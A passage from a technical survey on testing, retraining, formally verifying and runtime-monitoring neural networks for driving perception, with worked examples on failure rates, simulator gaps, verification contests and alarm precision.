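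The program takes one normally trained network and, in its best setting, five networks trained with the fault. Its seeds are a varied group of training images that the normal network gets right. It alters digits as DeepJanus does, by moving points of their curves. For the second task, estimating the direction of a person's gaze from a picture of an eye, it changes settings such as head angle or lighting, and a graphics program called UnityEyes draws the picture.

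Two fitness functions guide the search. The first adds up how close each of the five faulty networks is to a mistake:

$$f_1(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{5}\text{eval}_j(x)$$

For digits, eval is −1 if faulty network j gives the wrong answer. Otherwise it is the margin by which the correct class leads, as in DeepJanus. The program minimizes f₁. Suppose two of the five networks are wrong about an image and the other three are right by margins of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Then f₁ is 0.7 − 2 = −1.3. If a further change to the image makes the network with the 0.1 margin wrong too, without affecting the others, f₁ drops to 0.6 − 3 = −2.4. For gaze, eval is the tolerated error of 5 degrees minus the actual error, so it is negative when the actual error exceeds 5 degrees.

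The second function, f₂, rewards variety, as in DeepJanus. It is the distance from an input to the nearest case in the archive of good cases found so far, which the program tries to maximise. In each round, the search favours inputs that no other input beats on both functions and alters copies of them. It also replaces inputs that the normal network gets wrong, and some of the weakest inputs, with new ones made from the seeds. For digits, it used 100 inputs and 1,000 rounds.

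An input qualifies for the archive if the normal network handles it correctly and at least one faulty network does not. The archive keeps only one digit from each seed, the one with the lowest f₁, so that near-copies from a single seed cannot fill it. If two eye pictures are closer together than a set distance, the archive keeps only the one with the lower f₁. After the last round, the program adds the archive to the test set, and people label the new images. DeepCrime can then check whether the augmented test set detects the fault.

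Augmenting the test set raised its average ability to detect the chosen faults from 2% to 89% for digits and from 29% to 68% for gaze. The mean of these two gains is 63 percentage points, which the paper reports as a 63% average gain. The search added an average of only 19 digits per fault, but 517 eye pictures. Using five faulty networks instead of one raised the result only from 86% to 89% for digits, but from 40% to 68% for gaze.

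DLFuzz, the pixel-changing tool, reached 85% on digits, and its difference from DeepMetis was statistically significant for only two of the 12 faults. But it needed 91 images per fault, so people had almost five times as many to label as with DeepMetis. DeepJanus added eight images and reached 61%.

A team cannot generate tests for a fault it does not know about, so Riccio and colleagues also set one fault aside at a time. They augmented the test set with inputs generated for the other types of fault and checked whether the augmented set detected the one left out. It did in 82% of the runs (90% for digits and 71% for gaze), but a few faults almost always went undetected. For gaze, this took around 4,600 added pictures, more than the 4,000 in the original test set. The paper does not compare this with adding 4,600 ordinary pictures, so part of the success may come from having a larger test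 set.

### Weakened test sets and artificial faults

Riccio and colleagues deliberately weakened the starting test sets because the original sets already had mutation scores of 100% for digits and 92.5% for gaze, which left little to improve. For digits, they kept only the 4,813 of 10,000 images on which the network was fully confident. These images were so easy that testing on them did not detect the removal of almost 90% of the training data. Putting the other images back would have restored the score to 100% without any generator. The experiment shows that DeepMetis can repair a poor test set, but it provides little evidence that the tool would improve a good one.

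The faults were artificial as well, because the researchers knew of no public collection of real faults that others could reproduce. DeepCrime's faults have the advantage of resembling mistakes that developers have made, but we can only assume that a test set that catches them also catches real faults. When Kim and colleagues tried 101 such artificial faults on CIFAR-10, the ordinary test images detected 44, and slightly altered copies that the network still classified correctly detected 46. Altered images that the current network classifies correctly can thus be about as good as ordinary test images at revealing a badly trained network.

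DeepMetis also looks for images of this kind. The current network classifies them correctly, so they are mainly useful for catching faults in a later version, for example after a faulty batch of labels. The failures a fuzzer finds show what the current network gets wrong. A team may want both in its augmented test set, and a high mutation score does not make the fuzzer's images unnecessary. The standard digit images had a mutation score of 100%, yet DeepJanus found readable digits that a good classifier got wrong. The score is measured against the training data, so if no training image shows a sign through an icy lens, a test set can score 100% without one.

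## Does finding and repairing failures before deployment reduce hazards?

Retraining a network on generated failures usually makes its failure rate on similar tests drop sharply, but hazards on the road may drop far less. The reduction in hazards depends on how often the vehicle encounters the conditions that caused the failures and how it responds to a wrong output. Retraining can also cause new errors in conditions the network used to handle.

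### The failure rate in use

Take an invented sign reader that meets only three conditions.

| Condition | Share of images on the road | Failure rate | Contribution to the operational rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 97% | 0.1% | 0.097% |
| Rain | 2.9% | 2% | 0.058% |
| Low sun | 0.1% | 40% | 0.040% |

The operational failure rate R weights each condition's failure rate f by its frequency p:

$$R=\sum_i p_i f_i = 0.97\times 0.001+0.029\times 0.02+0.001\times 0.4=0.00195$$

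The network therefore fails on 0.195% of the images it processes in use. On an augmented test set with equal numbers of clear, rainy and low-sun images, it fails on (0.001 + 0.02 + 0.4)/3, or 14%, about 72 times the failure rate in use.

Suppose that retraining cuts the failure rate in low sun from 40% to 4%. The failure rate on the augmented set falls from 14% to 2%, a drop of about 86%, but the operational rate falls only from 0.195% to 0.159%, or about 18%. Halving the failures in clear weather would lower the operational rate by 25% but barely change the rate on the augmented set.

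Accounting for severity can reverse these priorities. Suppose a failure in low sun does 20 times as much harm as the others, perhaps because the same sun dazzles the driver who should correct it. When each contribution is multiplied by its severity, low sun accounts for 84% of the risk. The low-sun repair removes about 75% of the risk, while halving the clear-weather failures removes only 5%. The factor of 20 is invented, and a real team would have to justify its own figure because the choice of repair depends on it.

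These calculations assume that the low-sun images used are a random sample of all low-sun images, but generated failures are not a random sample. If a fuzzer saves only the images that the network misclassifies, the failure rate among them is always 100%, and weighting cannot convert that into a failure rate on the road.

In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025) trained a variational autoencoder to draw German traffic signs of a requested class, then used its images to test a classifier with 98.9% accuracy. The classifier failed on 1.7% of the images from random codes, and on 44% when a gradient search first adjusted each code by a limited amount. For a weaker classifier, the failure rate rose from about 8% without any adjustment to 49%, 76% and 91% as the researchers let the search move farther. Each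 classifier stayed the same throughout, so these percentages mostly reflect the strength of the search. Comparing classes under the same search is more useful. The weaker classifier failed on 2.6% of the "no entry" signs and 99.9% of the "bicycles crossing" signs, which suggests where a team should collect more data.

A team can test rare conditions heavily and still estimate the operational failure rate without bias. Nessler and colleagues allow testers to draw more samples from critical regions if they adapt the measure to match and can justify this mathematically. In the invented example, 10,000 random road images would include only about ten with a low sun, too few to distinguish a failure rate of 40% from one of 20%. With 1,000 randomly chosen low-sun images, the team would know that rate to within about three percentage points. It could then multiply the rate by 0.001, the condition's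 frequency, to get low sun's contribution to the overall failure rate. The frequency also needs evidence, because if low sun is really three times as common, its contribution triples.

### From single images to a moving car

Even a correct operational failure rate for single images does not measure the rate of hazards, because in a moving car each output affects what the camera sees next. If a steering network turns a little too far left, the next image shows the road from farther left, and the network has to recover from a position that its training images may not include.

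*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compares the two kinds of testing. It extends *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) from two steering networks to three. The researchers described driving scenes by 32 attributes, such as weather and road shape, and generated 90 scenarios that together covered every permitted pair of attribute values. In the offline test, they gave each network images from a correctly driven route and averaged its steering errors. In the online test, the network steered a simulated car, and they measured how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane.

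Ul Haq and colleagues needed roughly equivalent limits to compare the two tests. They allowed the car to stray about a metre from the centre. At 30 km/h, a car travels 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. If its course is wrong by 2.5 degrees, it drifts 22.5 × sin 2.5°, or about 0.98 metres, over that distance. They therefore set the limit for the offline test at an average steering error of 2.5 degrees.

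| Network | Passed both tests | Passed offline only | Passed online only | Failed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed in 46% to 63% of the scenarios, almost always because a network passed the offline test but the car then strayed. In one scenario the steering error stayed below one degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre. Small errors in the same direction add up, while errors that alternate between left and right largely cancel out, and an average of absolute errors cannot distinguish the two cases.

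Failing the offline test was a reliable warning, since the car also strayed in 74 of those 76 cases and stayed just within the limit in the other two only because the road was short. Passing was much less informative, because the car still strayed in 150 of the 194 cases that a network had passed offline, or 77%, compared with 83% of all cases. That high overall rate also means that these networks drove badly in the simulator, so the offline and simulator tests would probably disagree less often for a better network.

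For a sign reader, an image test can instead overstate how often the whole system fails, because a system that combines several frames, like the one Mishra and colleagues built, can ignore a mistake that the test would count as a failure. Image tests are not a safe substitute for testing the whole system with either kind of network.

Knowing in advance which scenarios need the simulator would save a lot of time, since each one took up to 20 or 30 minutes to run. Ul Haq and colleagues tried to learn rules for this from more than 700 scenarios. Their best rule for predicting that the image tests and the simulator would agree was right about 71% of the time, not often enough to justify skipping a simulation. A team can still run the faster image tests first and send a network back for repair if it fails them.

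### Simulated cars and physical cars

A network can also make larger errors on simulated images than on real ones. Ul Haq and colleagues matched stretches of real driving video with similar simulated ones and compared each network's average steering errors on the two. For Autumn and Komanda, the difference was within 2.5 degrees in over 95% of the pairs. For Chauffeur, it was within that limit in only 66%, and in the other pairs the error was always larger on the simulated images. Testing Chauffeur in this simulator would therefore reveal some failures that would not occur on real images.

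Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared a simulated car with a physical one. The physical car was a 1:16 scale model that drove at up to 5 km/h on an indoor track 11 metres long, and they built simulated copies of the car, camera and track. They trained three steering network designs for each setting and confirmed that all six networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the track. Then they corrupted the camera images during driving with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and contrast changes, at five levels of strength, which gave 285 pairs of runs.

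Stocco and colleagues scored each run by whether the car left the track, how early it did so and whether it returned. The physical and simulated cars scored the same in 58% of the pairs, while the physical car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%. The physical car left the track for good in 191 runs and the simulated car in 152, so a team relying on the simulator would have been somewhat too optimistic.

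Adversarial changes to the images had the opposite effect. In 36 pairs of runs, the physical car never did worse than the simulated one, and it did better in 16. Stocco and colleagues conclude that teams can test such attacks in simulation alone. The evidence is thin, because they used only one attack method, and 12 of the 20 ties came from one network design that failed every run in both settings.

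The experiment may understate the gap between simulation and reality because software added the fog and blur to the images from both cars, so the physical car never drove through real fog. It may also overstate the gap because the two cars used different networks, trained on different images, and some of the differences may come from the training rather than the setting. A scale model on one track provides little evidence about how large the gap is for a full-size car in traffic.

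Physical tests are slow, so Stocco and colleagues looked for a way to choose which ones to run. They ran each network several times on the same image, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and used the spread of the predicted steering angles as a measure of uncertainty. Of 86 tests that the simulated car had passed, the physical car failed 25. If they had repeated only the tests with above-median uncertainty on the track, they would have avoided 44 of the 86 runs and still found 21 of the 25 failures. The four missed failures are 16% of all the failures, though the paper reports them as 5%, which is their share of all 86 tests.

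### Retraining on the failures

The usual repair is to retrain the network on its failures, which gave DeepXplore's small digit classifiers a modest gain.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, used the method in a loop to test and retrain a network that finds cars in road scenes. Their program assembles each scene from 35 backgrounds and 36 car models and varies the cars' positions, the brightness, the contrast and other settings. Because the program places the cars, it has the correct answer for each scene. It runs the network on the scene and saves the scene as a counterexample if the network's precision (the share of reported cars that are real) or recall (the share of real cars that it finds) is below 75%. After collecting enough counterexamples, the team adds them to the training data, retrains the network and repeats the process.

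The program also records the settings of every counterexample, so that people can look for patterns and the next search can concentrate on them. Among 500 counterexamples, a forest road with a white car driving away appeared 13 times, which is a useful lead for further testing but accounts for under 3% of the failures. In another run, concentrating the search on such patterns produced 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling.

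The original network had precision and recall of over 98% on ordinary generated scenes. Dreossi and colleagues collected 1,500 counterexamples with each sampling method, used half for retraining and kept the rest for testing. The table shows the results on a mixture of the held-back counterexamples.

| Images added to the training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
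| Cropped, flipped or blurred copies | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Counterexamples from random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Counterexamples from evenly spread sampling | 79.8% | 88.3% |

Counterexamples helped more than altered copies of the old images. The comparison did not include adding 750 new scenes chosen at random, regardless of whether the network had failed on them, so part of the gain may come from the new arrangements of cars that any new scenes would contain. All the images were synthetic, so the result does not show how well the repaired network would do on photographs.

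Dreossi and colleagues repeated the loop to see whether the failures would run out. The first round of searching took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. They treat the increasing search time as an informal sign of assurance. The search drew scenes at random, so if each round collected a similar number of failures, the failure rate among generated scenes in the third round was about a quarter of the rate in the first. That is real progress within the space of scenes the program can draw, but the failures did not run out. After two rounds of retraining, the program could still collect a set on which the network's precision was only 53%.

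Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *RobOT*, choose the retraining cases by how much the network can learn from them. Their measure, first-order loss, is

$$\text{FOL}(x)=\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x J(x)\rVert_2$$

where J is the network's error on input x, the gradient ∇ₓJ shows how fast that error changes with the input, and ε is the permitted distance from the seed. A value near zero means that further small changes hardly increase the error, so the search has found approximately the worst case nearby. One of their selection rules takes half of its cases from the lowest values and half from the highest, to mix strong and weak cases. After each round of retraining, the program measures accuracy on a separate set of adversarial images and stops once it reaches a level that the user has set.

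Wang and colleagues compared their fuzzer, RobOT, with ADAPT, a tool guided by neuron coverage, on four image datasets, running them for 20 minutes each. ADAPT found more failures, about 17,900 on average compared with RobOT's 13,700, but retraining on them improved robustness by 34%, compared with 51% for RobOT's. The number of failures a tool finds is therefore a poor guide to how useful they are for repair.

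The repair did not transfer well to other kinds of failure. Wang and colleagues retrained networks on images from two standard attacks and then tested them on images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT. With the best selection rule, the digit classifier got 76% to 86% of these images right, but the classifier of small photographs (CIFAR-10) got only 18% to 25% right. If repair transfers this poorly between programs that all make small changes to an image, we can't assume that it transfers from generated fog to real fog.

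### New errors and used-up tests

Retraining can change every weight in the network, so it can cause regressions, which are errors on inputs that the previous version handled correctly. Wang and colleagues found that retraining with the attack images lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by less than 0.3 percentage points on three datasets. On house numbers, accuracy fell from 88.84% to 87.13%, or about 445 more errors on 26,032 images. The experiments in *FuzzInsight* showed that accuracy can fall much further when the extra cases come from only a few seeds.

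Retraining can introduce new errors even when average accuracy holds steady or rises. Suppose a network makes 100 errors on 10,000 test images before retraining and 80 afterwards. It may have corrected 60 old errors and introduced 40 new ones, some of which may involve stop signs. The team has to compare the two versions image by image to find the new errors, and then assess how severe they are.

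In Dreossi and colleagues' experiments, retraining on a small number of new failures undid much of an earlier repair. After the first round of retraining, their best network had a precision of 82.0% on the held-back failures from that round. When they added a small number of failures from the second round and retrained, precision on the first round's failures fell to 72.9%, although precision on the ordinary test scenes rose from 98.8% to 99.5%. A team that checked only the ordinary scenes would have missed the loss. Adding more of the second-round failures avoided it and raised precision on the first round's failures to 86.5%.

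Held-back failures revealed this problem because the network had not trained on them. Once a failure enters the training data, it is no longer an independent test. A network that has memorised 500 foggy images will classify all 500 correctly, but that doesn't show it can handle a new foggy image. Altered copies of a training photograph have the same weakness as tests, to a lesser degree.

Choosing between networks can also leak information from the held-back failures. Dreossi and colleagues continued with the best-scoring network in each round. If a team uses the held-back failures to make that choice, the winner's score will tend to be too high. Nessler and colleagues go further and argue that testers should draw the sample for the final measurement only after training has ended. A team can reuse one set of held-back failures to look for regressions during development, then estimate the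 operational rate on a new random sample. If the network fails that final test and the team retrains it in response, the team needs another new sample for the next estimate.

### Proving that no failure exists

However many tests a network passes, it could still fail on an input between them. Formal verification removes this doubt for a precisely defined set of inputs. For an image x₀ of class c, a typical property is

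$$\lVert x-x_0\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;F_c(x)>F_k(x)\quad\text{for every other class }k$$

where F gives the class scores. The condition on the left means that no number in the image changes by more than ε. A verifier tries to prove that the score for c stays highest for every such image, or else to find a counterexample.

Model B from the DeepXplore example is simple enough to verify by hand. It answers "car" when its score, x₁ − x₂, is positive, and its seed input is (0.6, 0.5). If each number may change by up to 0.04, the lowest possible score is 0.56 − 0.54 = 0.02, so the model answers "car" for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range. If each may change by up to 0.06, the lowest score is 0.54 − 0.56 = −0.02, so the input (0.54, 0.56) is a counterexample.

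In a large network, computing the exact lowest score usually takes too long, so verifiers compute a lower bound that is certain but may be too pessimistic. Suppose two units, u and v, always have the same output, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the score is u − v + 0.3. The true score is always 0.3. A tool that bounds the units separately has to allow for u = 0 and v = 1, which gives a lower bound of −0.7, too low to prove that the score stays positive. The tool can then split the range into quarters. When u and v are in the same quarter, they differ by at most 0.25, so the bound rises to 0.05. Because u and v are always equal, four such proofs cover every case. Many current tools are based on this method, called branch and bound. Its running time can grow exponentially because each range may need to be split repeatedly.

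In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a contest in which verification tools had a limited time to solve each of 3,618 problems from 30 benchmarks. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer, because a false proof is worse than no proof. α,β-CROWN, which combines fast bounds with branch and bound, took first place.

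The largest image classifier in the competition was VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, but its benchmark contained only 18 problems. In some of them, only one pixel could change. The vision transformers, a more recent kind of image network, had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. They classified only about 60% of ordinary small photographs correctly, and their problems allowed each pixel value to change by only 1/255 of its range.

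The traffic-sign benchmark used three simplified networks, which restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 and read images of 30 to 64 pixels on a side. The best of them was 96.45% accurate on German signs. For each network, the organisers picked three test images and five limits on how much each pixel could change, giving 45 problems. Solving all 45 would show only how the networks behave under small changes to at most nine images. It would not show how they behave in fog or low sun, which change an image by much more than these limits and in ways that nobody can write down as a simple range for each pixel.

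Verification is more useful for reducing hazards when a network has a few inputs with clear meanings. One benchmark uses an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, where a range of inputs can describe a whole class of situations. Another applies this idea to cameras by connecting an image generator to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A proof then covers every picture the generator can draw within chosen ranges of these inputs. Such ranges can describe a condition like "slightly left of the centre line" far more closely than a limit on pixel changes can. Engineers still have to test whether the generator's pictures match what the aircraft's camera would record.

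## How does a runtime monitor catch errors that testing missed?

After testing, repair and verification, a network will still have undiscovered failures. A runtime monitor has to catch them without knowing the right answer, because a moving car has no oracle to supply it. According to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023), the monitor can instead compare the network's output with data from another sensor, check it against physical laws, look for sudden changes between frames, or examine the activations that led to the output.

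### From an image to an alarm

Most monitors observe the camera image, the network's activations or its output, and compute a score that should be higher when the output is less trustworthy. If the score exceeds a threshold that engineers set before deployment, the monitor raises an alarm and the system starts its fallback.

Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues point out in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that a tester has to produce an example of each condition, whereas a monitor checks the inputs the system receives in use. If ice on the lens blurs the edges of a sign, for example, a monitor may react to the blur. The difficulty is finding a score that rises when the network is wrong. Most monitors have to learn what is normal from the network's training images alone, because nobody has examples of future failures.

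The alarm also has to come early enough for the fallback to work. If a camera system processes 10 images per second, a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres between images. If the monitor needs five suspicious images in a row to raise an alarm, the car travels about 7 metres before the fallback begins.

### Checking the image

SelfOracle, which Riccio and Tonella used to filter out invalid test images, began as a monitor for driving networks. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, train an autoencoder to compress and rebuild images from normal driving. The score is the average squared difference between the camera image x and the rebuilt image x′:

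$$e(x)=\frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\big(x_{i,j,c}-x'_{i,j,c}\big)^2$$

where W and H are the image's width and height in pixels and C is the number of colour channels. An unfamiliar scene such as a snowstorm usually raises the score.

SelfOracle sets its threshold as it does when filtering test images, by fitting a gamma distribution to the scores of normal images and choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms. A gamma distribution suits positive quantities with a long tail of high values. In one example from the paper, the distribution has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average score is 15/392, or about 0.038. Accepting false alarms on 1% of normal images gives a threshold of about 0.065, and accepting 5% lowers it to about 0.056.

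A single odd image seldom affects the car's course, so SelfOracle averages the scores of several recent images before comparing them with the threshold. Suppose it averages five images, the normal score is 0.04 and the threshold is 0.065. One image with a score of 0.12 raises the average only to 0.056, so it doesn't cause a false alarm. If fog suddenly raises every score to 0.08, the average crosses the threshold at the fourth foggy image, three images later than it would without averaging.

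An input monitor works with any network because it examines only the network's inputs. For the same reason, it would give identical alarms for two networks with quite different weaknesses. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) add that an autoencoder may learn different features than the network it is meant to protect, even when both learn from the same images.

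### Checking the activations

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) monitor the network's own activations. They run the trained network on its training images and keep the images that it classifies correctly. For each class, they record the lowest and highest activation that these images produce in every neuron of a layer near the output. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. In operation, the monitor looks up the box for the class that the network predicts and raises an alarm if any activation lies outside its range.

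Suppose the monitor watches two neurons, and training images of the class "stop" produced activations in the ranges

$$a_1\in[0.2,\;1.1],\qquad a_2\in[0,\;0.8]$$

Suppose the network classifies a new image as "stop" with activations of (0.5, 0.9). The monitor raises an alarm because 0.9 is above 0.8, even though the other activation is within its range. If the activations are (0.4, 0.6), both are within their ranges and the monitor accepts the classification. It would accept it even if the image showed a "no entry" sign, because it checks only that the activations are no more extreme than those of genuine stop signs.

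Engineers can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms. If every range grows by 10% around its centre, the second range becomes [−0.04, 0.84]. An activation of 0.83 would pass, while 0.9 would still cause an alarm. Henzinger and his co-authors used 10% for German traffic signs, where the average class has only about 900 training images, too few to show the full range of normal activations. They also found that one box per class was often too coarse. Their program therefore sorts each class's activations into clusters and draws a box around every cluster, which excludes some of the empty space that one large box would cover.

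Checking a box takes two comparisons per neuron, and the monitor took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop. The researchers trained each network on some of a dataset's classes, then tested the monitor on images from all of them, so the remaining classes were new to the network. Watching several layers at once added warnings, most of them correct. On handwritten digits with five known classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all the false alarms. But the researchers chose 9% by looking at the test results, which a team cannot do for images that have yet to arrive.

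### Checking the output

The simplest output monitor raises an alarm when the network's highest class score is too low. But networks often give high scores to images that belong to none of their classes. Cheng and colleagues showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits, and for about 4,000 of them the highest score was between 0.95 and 1. A monitor that accepted every score above 0.95 would have accepted those roughly 4,000 pictures as digits.

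One remedy, temperature scaling, divides the raw class scores z by a constant T greater than 1 before applying softmax:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Suppose the raw scores are 12, 2 and 1 for one image and 6, 2 and 1 for another. Ordinary softmax gives top scores of 0.9999 and 0.976, so both look safe. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature of T = 3 before softmax lowers the top scores to 0.94 and 0.69, which a threshold can separate more easily. The predicted class stays the same. In the digit experiment, a T of 3 and a threshold of 0.6 rejected much of the clothing and kept most of the digits. Cheng and colleagues themselves criticise this test because clothing was the only kind of strange input.

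A steering network has no class scores, so monitors measure how much repeated predictions disagree. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compare two ways of doing this. Monte Carlo dropout uses the repeated runs with randomly switched-off units that helped Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella choose tests for their physical car. A deep ensemble runs several networks with the same design and training data that started training from different random weights. The system steers by the average prediction, and the spread serves as the score. In *MarMot* (2023), for example, the score for an ensemble of ten driving networks is the standard deviation of their outputs:

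$$u(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(f_n(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2}$$

where f_n(x) is the steering angle from network n and f̄(x) is the average of all N angles. If three networks predict angles of 2, 3 and 4 degrees, the average is 3 and the spread is about 0.8. If they predict −5, 3 and 11 degrees, the average is still 3, but the spread is about 6.5, a strong reason to distrust it. The ensemble has to run every network on every image and, like DeepXplore's comparison of networks, misses any error that all of its members make.

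Monitors can also check whether detections make sense for the scene. A parked car should not vanish and reappear from frame to frame, so flickering detections suggest an error. A second sensor helps check shape and distance, but Ferreira and colleagues note that it helps little with classification. For example, a laser scanner can confirm that a flat plate stands beside the road but cannot read the number on it.

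### Why most alarms can be false

Two rates describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of wrong outputs that cause an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that cause one:

$$d=\frac{\text{alarms on wrong outputs}}{\text{all wrong outputs}},\qquad a=\frac{\text{alarms on correct outputs}}{\text{all correct outputs}}$$

Suppose a sign reader misclassifies 0.2% of its images, and a monitor detects 90% of those errors but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the correctly classified images. Over 100,000 images, the sign reader would make about 200 errors. The monitor would catch about 180 of them and miss 20, and it would raise about 998 false alarms.

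| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Correct outputs | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |

Only 180 of the 1,178 alarms are genuine, or about 15%. The monitor is right about 99% of the correct outputs, but there are 499 times as many correct outputs as wrong ones. If e is the network's error rate, the share of genuine alarms, known as precision, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{d\,e}{d\,e+a\,(1-e)}$$

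Improving the network lowers its error rate, e, so the same monitor's alarms become less reliable. If retraining halved e to 0.1% and both of the monitor's rates stayed the same, only about 8% of its alarms would be genuine.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors. Suppose it cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 50%. The monitor then raises about 100 genuine and 100 false alarms, but it misses 100 errors instead of 20. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the car responds to an alarm. A false alarm does little harm if the car only waits for a clearer image of the sign, and much more if it brakes hard in traffic. Counting alarms per image also exaggerates the nuisance somewhat, because one harmless patch of fog can cause hundreds of alarms in a row that a driver would experience as one.

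Common benchmark figures can hide this problem. One measure in the survey by Ferreira and colleagues is the detection rate when the monitor's threshold is set to accept 95% of valid inputs. For the sign reader, that threshold would produce 4,990 false alarms, so even if the monitor detected all 200 errors, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be genuine.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many monitors are really detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Their developers assume that a network works well on images like its training data and badly on others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, object that an unfamiliar input and an error are different things. If f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) the correct one, they define a perfect monitor as one that raises an alarm exactly when

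$$f(x)\neq\Omega(x)$$

Unlike this monitor, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise false alarms on strange images that the network classifies correctly, and it would miss errors on ordinary ones. A network can make errors even on its training images. In one example, the network misclassified 127 of its 50,000.

It is also hard to decide how unfamiliar an input must be before the monitor should raise an alarm. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images to three levels, and accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. The images already look unusual at the mildest level, but a monitor that rejected all of them would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught.

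To measure the effect, Guérin and colleagues tested two network designs on three image datasets, each combined with nine sets of unfamiliar images, which gave 54 scenarios. Some of the unfamiliar images showed new classes, others were brightened, blurred or pixelated, and others were adversarial. The researchers knew which set each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. With new classes, which the network can never classify correctly, the detector's median detection rate for errors was still below 93%, and the errors it missed were all on familiar images. It missed a larger share of errors when the unfamiliar images were altered or adversarial.

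These results depend on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. At the accuracies above, the network would make 630 errors on 10,000 original photographs and 4,480 on 10,000 copies brightened to the middle level. A detector that rejected every brightened copy and no originals would catch 88% of these errors, but it would also discard 5,520 correct answers. If only 1% of 10,000 images were brightened, it would catch about 45 of 669 errors, or 7%. Most images on the road are ordinary, so detecting unfamiliar inputs could miss a much larger share of errors there than in the benchmark. But if errors on unfamiliar images are more dangerous than other errors, the detector could still reduce risk by more than the share of errors it catches.

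Guérin and colleagues also tested six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on whether the goal was to detect errors or unfamiliar inputs. The box monitor detected the largest share of errors, but not of unfamiliar inputs. A simple version with one box per class detected 75% of errors on average, and 77% when the researchers built the boxes only from correctly classified training images. About 68% of its alarms were genuine. The tests included many unfamiliar images and many errors, so this figure would be lower for a network that is usually right.

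Later work has largely adopted this view. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with cameras that guide aircraft landings, treats unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error. Under this view, a team has to measure its monitor again after every retraining, because networks differ in which inputs they get right.

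*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that first identifies the internal features the network normally relies on, then rejects the output when those features are missing. Similarly, a monitor for a sign reader would reject the answer "stop" if none of the network's features for red edges or an octagon were active, however confident the network was. Such a monitor could catch an unsupported answer even when the image looks ordinary.

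### Predicting when a simulated car will fail

A useful alarm for a driving network has to come before the car leaves the road. Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle in the Udacity driving simulator with three steering networks, three tracks and eight conditions, for a total of 72 runs of two laps each. One condition matched the training data. The others added rain, snow, fog, a day-night cycle, or that cycle with one of these kinds of weather. The simulator recorded every collision and every time the car left the road.

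The researchers divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. A prediction counted only if SelfOracle raised an alarm in a window that ended more than four seconds before the failure, to leave time for a fallback. The paper reports that SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. The detailed results for DAVE-2, a steering network designed by Nvidia, are less favourable. They are for the version of SelfOracle that uses a variational autoencoder, at two thresholds.

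| | Threshold for 5% expected false alarms | Threshold for 1% expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted | 149 of 196 | 107 of 196 |
| False alarms in changed conditions | 304 | 183 |
| Share of those alarms that were genuine | 33% | 37% |
| False-alarm rate in changed conditions | 13.4% | 5.8% |
| False-alarm rate in normal conditions | 4.2% | 0.3% |

For this network, no threshold gave both a high detection rate and a very low false-alarm rate. The thresholds kept false alarms in normal driving below the expected level, but the rate was several times higher in changed weather. This fits Guérin and colleagues' argument, since the network often drove safely through weather it had never seen. Some of these false alarms may have been sensible warnings, because an alarm counted as false if the car wobbled but stayed on the road.

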